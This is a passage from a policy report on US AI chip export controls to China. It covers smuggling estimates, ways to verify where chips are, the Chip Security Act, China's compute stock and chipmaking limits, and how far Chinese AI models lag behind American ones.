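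One large buyer can change the total. Megaspeed's $2 billion would have bought about 56,000 chips at the same price. If they all went to China, they would equal 40% of CNAS's central estimate for a year. If they are all still in Malaysia, none belong in the total, even if Chinese companies rent them.

Trade figures don't show how many chips get through either. Nvidia records sales by where customers book their invoices, which can differ from where the chips are shipped. It records a large share of its sales in Singapore, and some observers suspected smuggling on that scale, but it says shipments to customers there brought in only 2% of its annual revenue, as Fortune (2025) reported. Rule changes make later years even harder to estimate. For example, an H20 could legally enter China without a licence in March 2025 but needed one a month later.

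### Checking documents, sites and customers

Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten ways to verify compliance that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put in place within about a year. The table gives their ratings for seven.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Traces a sample of chips through contracts and shipping records | Low | Largely |
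| On-site inspection | Visits and compares serial numbers with records | High | Yes |
| Remote video inspection | Views the data centre by camera | Medium | Largely |
| Random return requests | Asks the owner to send back chosen chips at short notice | High | No |
| Delay-based location | Times a chip's reply to a trusted server | High | No |
| Enhanced customer checks | Searches for hidden owners and links to listed companies | Medium | Yes |
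| Audits of rented compute | Checks how much capacity a cloud company provides to its customers | Medium | No |

In the alleged Super Micro scheme, forged paperwork could have passed a document check, and a camera could have shown the same replicas that an inspector saw. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the company's representatives, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. A random return request could have exposed the replicas without a visit, because the owner would have had to produce a real chip.

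Sampling works well against large diversions. If 10% of a data centre's chips are missing and an auditor asks for 20 at random, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the chance of detecting the loss falls to about 18%. Catching small thefts would require a much larger sample, which is expensive when each sampled chip has to come out of service and travel abroad.

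A search of ownership records might have raised questions about Megaspeed's funding before the first sale, but it could not have shown where the chips went later. Location checks could have shown that, but not who owned the company or rented its chips.

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors because it cannot visit enough sites itself. No such accreditation exists yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, BIS would also have to guard against auditors who are lenient with their clients.

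### Chips that report where they are

A delay-based check uses the fact that signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be no further away than:

200 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

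If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres to the north. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

Slow networks make the location estimate less precise. A reply to a landmark in Hanoi after 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,000 kilometres, which includes much of southern China. A chip in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet does not reply. Someone then has to find out whether there is a technical fault or the owner has sold the chip, so the method helps inspectors decide where to look but does not replace them.

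Nvidia announced a similar requirement on 30 November 2026. Non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software covers over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, fewer than CNAS's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after delivery. It has not said what happens to a customer that refuses to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

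### Meters and locks inside the chip

Other proposals would build controls into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records are among the most ready to use, since they already show which chips a customer used and for how long. An on-chip meter that counts calculations still needs research and development because nobody has built a working prototype.

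Engineers have proposed three kinds of meter. The first would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when the owner's usage allowance runs out. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take up at most:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The blocks would take up little silicon, but each would be exposed to physical tampering. A second design puts one guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The guard processor is easier to protect, but it could slow the chip down, and the whole system depends on it. The third design would reuse performance counters that the H100 already has. This would cost the least, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's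 firmware.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By that estimate, if development of meters began in late 2026, they would become common between mid-2032 and late 2034, and chips already in use would still lack them. Meters might eventually help enforce limits on rented compute, where the chip stays in place and only its use matters. A software check of a chip's location is much more relevant to smuggling in the next few years.

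Software can already classify what customers do with rented chips. In one test that Ansari cites, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers have not systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these methods legal requirements. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Senate's defence bill included it by November, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

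Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to put it in the final defence package, along with the MATCH Act and a bill to restrict chip sales to China. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December. People familiar with the three bills told Eastland that the texts had changed little in the negotiations, so the version of the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June is probably a good guide to its terms.

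Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent to or transferred within any foreign country. The term covers on-site audits, attestations and location checks with landmark servers. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept a written attestation from an American company that keeps continuous control of its chips in Germany, and require location checks from a reseller in Thailand.

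The department would report its plans to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and make them final within a year. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 18 July, 16 September and 20 December 2027. The department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, similar to the registry Belfield proposed.

Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. It would not apply to chips in the United States. The rule would cover a chip already in Malaysia only when someone exported or transferred it again, so a data centre's existing stock could go unchecked for years. The department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

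### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have technical experts evaluate the options before it legislates.

The objection that chip tracking is not feasible is now much weaker. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds makes it even harder to argue that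 the technology does not exist. But using a tool on 100,000 chips with mostly willing customers is a limited test of how well it would work against smugglers.

The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. A location check reveals much less than Clipper did, because it needs only a signed reply and no access to the customer's data. But it adds software that must answer outside messages, which gives attackers another target.

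Foreign buyers may distrust the chips even if the location software is safe. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Audits or attestations would let some buyers avoid the software, but only if the Commerce Department accepts them for the buyers' region.

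The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It put the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year. But CBO's rules do not count new export licence conditions as a mandate, so that figure excludes the cost of the security mechanisms that licensed exporters would have to adopt and does not address industry's main complaint about cost.

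### How partner governments enforce

Singapore has acted mainly against false statements. In early 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States where they ended up, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed also concerns potentially false declarations. Prosecutors can pursue a false statement made in Singapore under local law, without having to enforce an American licence rule. If an exporter told the truth and a later owner diverted the servers from Malaysia, Singapore would have much less to investigate.

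In July 2025, Malaysia introduced its own rule requiring anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and notify the government at least 30 days before shipping, as Fortune (2025) reported. Malaysia can charge smugglers under the rule, but they will not send the notice, so enforcement depends on customs checks and on knowing which chips are in the country. In November 2026, Malaysia was investigating possible re-exports, and its trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose which companies bought its chips there.

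Taiwanese companies make the chips and assemble many of the servers, so Taiwan's customs officers see shipments earlier in the route, including some that US customs never sees. Under Taiwanese law, exporting strategic goods to restricted destinations without a license can bring up to five years in prison. But officers have little reason to stop a shipment whose papers name an ordinary Malaysian customer, even if someone will divert it after it arrives.

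In the Netherlands, customs inspects exports and the fiscal investigation service handles criminal cases. In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing files with sensitive chip information to Russia. He had broken EU sanctions, which apply in every member state, but the case did not involve machines. The EU has controlled AI chips only since November 2025, so Dutch enforcement against chip smugglers has barely been tested.

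### The weakest enforcer

No common inspectorate can follow a chip across these borders, so smugglers can choose the country that checks least. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and can sell it in China for $45,000. If q is the chance that officials seize it on the way, smuggling pays on average when:

(1 − q) × 45,000 > 30,000, so q < 1/3

Suppose three countries seize 50% of the smuggled chips that pass through them and a fourth seizes 10%. Smugglers lose money in the first three, but make an average of $10,500 per chip in the fourth. Even if the first three raised their rate to 90%, smuggling through the fourth would still be profitable. If scarcity pushes the price in China up to $60,000, the fourth country would have to seize half the chips to make smuggling unprofitable. These numbers are invented and leave out the risk of prison, which would lower the required seizure rate,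 but only where the authorities prosecute.

Smugglers cannot move unlimited volumes through a country with weak enforcement, however, because sellers and intelligence agencies would notice if a small economy suddenly imported 100,000 AI chips. The United States can also close a route from the supply side, as it tried to do with the five-country licence requirement. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Such measures can work without local inspectors, but they also stop honest buyers, and smugglers may move to a country the rule does not name.

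Governments could make better use of the inspectors they have by sharing information. Wassenaar members notify one another of certain refused licences, and EU member states exchange information on refusals and enforcement. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand formed a group on export enforcement. Many of the suspect shipments passed through Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, which belong to none of these arrangements.

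Cooperation with those three is mostly case by case, as in the joint inspection of Megaspeed. Tracing a chip from Taiwan through Singapore to a Malaysian data centre would require serial numbers, customs declarations and sales records from several governments and companies. Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without formal agreements, because investigators would need access to foreign companies' records and perhaps their sites.

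## How much computing power have the controls kept from China?

By late 2026, Chinese companies probably had access to 3 to 6 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, including chips they rented abroad. The United States had more than 30 million. The controls explain part of that gap, but nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them. A rough estimate of the loss is a few million H100-equivalents. China also struggles to make its own chips, partly because other governments withhold the best chipmaking machines and memory.

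### How analysts count compute

The H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing AI chips' computing power to that of Nvidia's H100. Analysts usually divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents.

Counting the chips is harder. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Nvidia's sales figures often don't show where its chips ended up, so Epoch AI also uses customs records. By that method, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, and they place a chip in Malaysia even if a Chinese company rents it.

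Analysts can use the supply of parts to estimate how many chips China makes, since a factory cannot finish more processors than it has memory for. They can also study satellite images of data centres.

Another approach is to estimate how much compute China's AI companies need for their work. The newsletter ChinaTalk did this in April 2026 and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as a colleague's separate count of chips (*How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*). ChinaTalk admitted that the method involved more guesswork than counting chips. For example, it requires an assumption about how much of the time the chips are busy, and halving that figure doubles the estimated number of chips.

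### How the unit changes the answer

Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. By arithmetic speed, they equal about 224,000 H100s. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so by memory speed, in terabytes a second, the same chips equal:

1,495,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million H100s

That is eight times as many. Arithmetic speed is the better guide for training a model, and memory speed often matters more for running one.

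Comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia also depend on the unit. The chip output figures below come from Epoch AI and the power figures from SemiAnalysis, as cited in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026).

| Measure | China or Huawei | US or Nvidia | Chinese figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity by power | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |
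| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 25% |
| Peak compute of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 4% |

The power figures make China look strongest because they include ordinary data centres and don't measure how much computing each watt produces. In chip counts, a Huawei processor counts the same as an Nvidia processor that is several times as fast.

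H100-equivalents also tend to make the gap look wider over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while memory speed took more than three years to double. A company that is four years behind therefore looks much further behind in arithmetic than in memory.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if China received no AI chips by export or smuggling, the United States would produce 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026. The result depended on whether it rated Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their speed on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

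### China's compute in four parts

In an October 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had about one million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips, and that Chinese companies could rent almost another million in data centres in South-East Asia. He estimated the American stock at "upwards of thirty million", which is 30 times China's stock of domestic chips and 15 times the total including rented ones.

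Those figures leave out the foreign chips inside China. Zakaria's fuller count from April 2026 includes them:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
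| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The legal figure is the most reliable because it comes largely from listed companies' accounts. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute. The smuggling figure comes from a simulation based on press reports and court cases.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which excludes rented chips. The two groups use some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

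Later estimates are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million, including rented chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of that compute coming from American-designed chips. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up roughly a fifth of China's supply, including about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters fit for training the most advanced models. If those 1.2 million were at most a fifth of the supply, the total was at least 6 million. Some of the rise since April must be real, since Huawei and the overseas data centres kept adding chips, but much of it may come from different assumptions.

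Figures of 4.6 million for China and 30 million for the United States give an American lead of about 6.5 to 1. Epoch AI's shares, which are based on customs data, give about 7 to 1. Both ratios are much smaller than 30 to 1, mainly because they include China's foreign chips. The Institute for Progress puts the lead at about 16 to 1 for compute used in training.

### The rented part

Rented compute is the least certain of the four parts. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk's April estimate took the known Chinese projects abroad and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones.

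Data on individual sites have improved since then. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added from January to October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably have Chinese tenants. Three sites in Johor held roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI had linked to Chinese tenants.

These rented chips are more useful to Chinese developers than their share of the total suggests, because many are Nvidia's newest and they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk counts rented chips as a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. In April it had doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because of network delays. That was probably too cautious, since chips in a training run exchange data mostly with nearby chips in the same data centre.

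### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, examines one of China's largest AI data centres. The site, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. That ratio implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100-equivalents, which exceeds ChinaTalk's April estimate for all Chinese-made AI chips.

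Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how the researchers counted and measured the cooling towers in satellite images. They used the towers' size to work out how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and from that how much electricity the computers inside could use. The total for the four buildings with dense cooling was 286 megawatts. As a check, they looked at the site's electrical substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which can supply 230.

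A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also looks for signs of activity. Coloured streaks on the cooling fans show that the fans were turning, and parked cars help to date the opening of one building. Three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment.

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The compute estimate is therefore less certain than the power estimate, but even if it were off by a third in either direction, Horinger would have only about 5% or 9% of Colossus 2's compute.

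Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Electricity is unlikely to limit it, because Inner Mongolia has a large surplus and data centres in the city of Ulanqab pay less than half the industrial price in Beijing. But SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Chinese chips, so a Chinese site would have only 40% of the compute of an American site with the same electricity.

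### Why China cannot make enough chips

Huawei cannot make up for weaker chips by selling more of them. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company lacked the capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

One reason is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, lacks EUV machines. It has to print its finest layers with DUV machines, splitting each dense pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. A layer that needs four passes takes about four times as much machine time as one that needs a single pass. Each pass also has to line up almost perfectly with the last, or the chips fail. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes the method as slower and more costly, with far fewer working chips, but warns that China could still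 use it at scale.

In September 2026 CNAS estimated that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, against 90% at TSMC, according to Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. For the same number of working chips of the same size, SMIC would therefore have to start about three and a half times as many:

90 ÷ 26 ≈ 3.5

Large chips suffer most, because each extra square millimetre is another place for a defect. Suppose half of all 400-square-millimetre dies work. With the same density of defects, the share of 665-square-millimetre dies that work is:

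0.5^(665 ÷ 400) ≈ 32%

These are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's Ascend 950 and its predecessor, the 910C. Each chip contains two dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 to get more that work, since it now depends more on SMIC. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, and a teardown of the chip found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of the "domestic" compute in the estimates above therefore came from foreign factories.

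Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It breaks down Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year by the memory they use:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
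| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

The largest Chinese producer, CXMT, has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* in the Hindustan Times.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That is barely more than its total for 2026, and about 1% of Nvidia's projected output. Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to change this. Huawei would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output if it had ten times as much smuggled memory as domestic supply, which would cost more than $40 billion.

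In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. By then, the weaker performance of each chip would limit Huawei more than the shortage of memory. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

### Lithography machines and the next decade

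China has continued to import many DUV machines. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, estimates that China bought about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, close to two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. At the price he gives, $60 million to $80 million each, the two years' purchases cost between $10.8 billion and $14.4 billion.

Brown's *DUV Immersion Lithography*, which he discussed on ChinaTalk in October 2026, estimates how many AI chips China could make if lithography were its only limit. It assumes that China learns to make its own etching and deposition machines, moves every immersion machine it already has to its most advanced factories, and makes only AI chips there. Even then, China would produce only about a tenth as much as the United States through 2035.

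Brown finds that if imports continue at the rate of 2024 and 2025, China could come close to the United States in ten years, or even catch up. This would require American production to level off while China accelerated its own production and gave priority to AI. He does not present this as the likely outcome.

Brown's ceiling is useful because its assumptions strongly favor China. If the existing machines could produce at most a tenth of American output under those assumptions, they would produce less in practice. The ceiling is also consistent with Epoch AI's lower figures, which reflect the memory shortage. A ban on new DUV machines would probably change Chinese output little in 2027, when memory is scarce, and much more in the 2030s.

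The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* is less reassuring about the chipmaking machines already in China. It argues that Huawei will be able to make enough chips to contest American leadership unless the allies restrict upgrades and servicing as well as new purchases. The disagreement is partly over how many chips would be enough, since a tenth of American production would still be a very large number.

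China could also replace ASML's machines with its own. It planned to build around five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of its recent yearly imports, and they would have to be precise enough for AI chips. Brown does not expect China to have enough machines of sufficient quality until the 2030s.

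### What the American chip rules withheld

The October 2022 rule kept little raw computing power from Chinese buyers. ChinaTalk counts each of the roughly 116,000 H800s that China bought as one H100-equivalent, because Nvidia had mainly slowed the connections between chips.

The 2023 rule had a much larger effect. If Chinese customers had bought H100s instead of their 1.5 million H20s, they would have gained:

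1,495,000 − 224,000 ≈ 1.27 million H100-equivalents

That is probably an upper limit for those sales, because H100s cost more and were in short supply. It also leaves out chips buyers would have ordered after April 2025, when the government stopped H20 sales.

Licence applications give a more direct count. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that a House committee released in November 2026. BIS returned all the applications without action. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips alone would have roughly doubled China's compute abroad. However, the companies may have asked for more than they expected to get, and they could make up some of the loss by renting.

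A broader estimate has to assume what share of the world's chips China would have bought. If the 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States are 72% of the world's total, that total is about 42 million, and China's 10% is about 4.2 million. Suppose China would have had 20% without any controls:

42 million × (20% − 10%) ≈ 4.2 million H100-equivalents

If the share is 15%, the loss falls to 2.1 million, and if it is 30%, the loss rises to 8.4 million. Nobody knows the right share. The calculation also treats the world's supply of chips as fixed, which is fairly realistic for years when Nvidia could sell every chip it made. If supply is fixed, most of the chips China did not get went to American buyers, so the controls widened the gap by increasing American computing power as well as limiting China's.

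### What the tool controls did, and what Beijing did itself

The Dutch refusal to export EUV machines has probably done more than any other allied control to limit Chinese production. It began before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, so a count that starts that year leaves it out. The lack of EUV machines explains only part of SMIC's gap with TSMC, which also made its first 7-nanometre chips without them and got good results. SMIC has less experience and cannot buy some of the other equipment it needs, so it would probably have trailed TSMC in any case.

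There is less evidence that the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 have had a large effect so far. China bought about 180 immersion lithography machines in the two years after the Netherlands began to restrict them. The Dutch rules kept the most precise models from SMIC, but it could still buy models good enough to make 7-nanometre chips. No public estimate separates the effect of Japan's controls from that of American controls on similar equipment.

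Some of Huawei's shortage comes from American rules on chips rather than from rules on chipmaking machines. TSMC could make Huawei's processors in large numbers if US law allowed it, and Huawei would then not need SMIC or SMIC's DUV machines.

Part of the shortfall in 2026 is also Beijing's choice. To encourage companies to use domestic chips, Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, which BIS now reviews for export case by case. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Regulators have also told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by Heffernan.

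*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Beijing opened its market and BIS approved the licences, the chip controls could lose most of their effect within a year or two.

Some of China's current restrictions on chip imports are probably a response to American export controls, because China had less reason to turn away Nvidia's best products while it could rely on getting them. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and the Institute for Progress expects Beijing to favour Chinese chips whatever American policy is, through procurement rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure.

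Chinese companies' share of their home market is a poor measure of their progress in AI chips. The bank UBS expects them to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. They could reach that share partly because foreign chips stay out, even if total supply falls well short of demand.

### How much more the rental rule could withhold

Until November 2026, China recovered some of the lost compute by renting it. ChinaTalk modelled how long the new rental rule would delay China in reaching a given level of compute for advanced training, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, the delay grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, so stopping half would cause a delay of five or six months.

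The effect on China's rented compute depends heavily on the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of those chips are used only to recommend videos, China could keep using a large part of the compute it rents.

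## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI, and what have they cost?

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by about three to seven months on most tests, even though the United States had roughly seven times as much compute. Nobody knows how well Chinese developers would have done if they could have bought all the chips they wanted, so the short lag does not show that the controls failed. The controls have cost American companies sales and market value and given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from one another.

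### How a wide gap in compute becomes a short lag

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, and a company that is behind keeps adding chips. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to a third every year, while a Chinese developer's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. What it can do with its chips then grows 7.5-fold a year. If an American rival has seven times its compute, the Chinese developer reaches the rival's present level after:

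ln 7 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.97 years

If the rival has fourteen times its compute, it takes 1.31 years. The growth rates are invented, but they show why a control that halves China's compute might set its models back by only about four months.

Most measured lags are shorter than the year in this example, partly because a follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Many American companies took longer, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

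A shortage of chips also pushes developers to use them more efficiently. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) pointed to Tencent, which powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s it could buy legally, and concluded that such gains had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. But American developers can use the same methods on more chips, so efficiency narrows the gap only if Chinese developers are better at it.

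Distillation also helps, because it lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. The developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and credits changes to the architecture. Chip controls do nothing about distillation, so the companies that run the stronger models have to detect and block it themselves.

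Developers also need chips to run finished models for customers, and they need more as they gain users. A shortage may therefore lead to slow service, high prices or fewer customers well before it lowers the models' test scores.

Training increasingly resembles serving. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers give it tasks to practise on, and it generates a great deal of text doing them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that such post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Chips with fast memory, such as the H20, are probably better suited to post-training than to the initial training on text.

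### Measuring the lag

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Analysts therefore often compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

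Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. Amazon faces no export controls on the chips it buys for use in the United States, so its longer lag must have other causes, and some of them probably affect Moonshot too.

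Other analysts get longer lags with different tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index and publishes a separate estimate for cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers cannot see.

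| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
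| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

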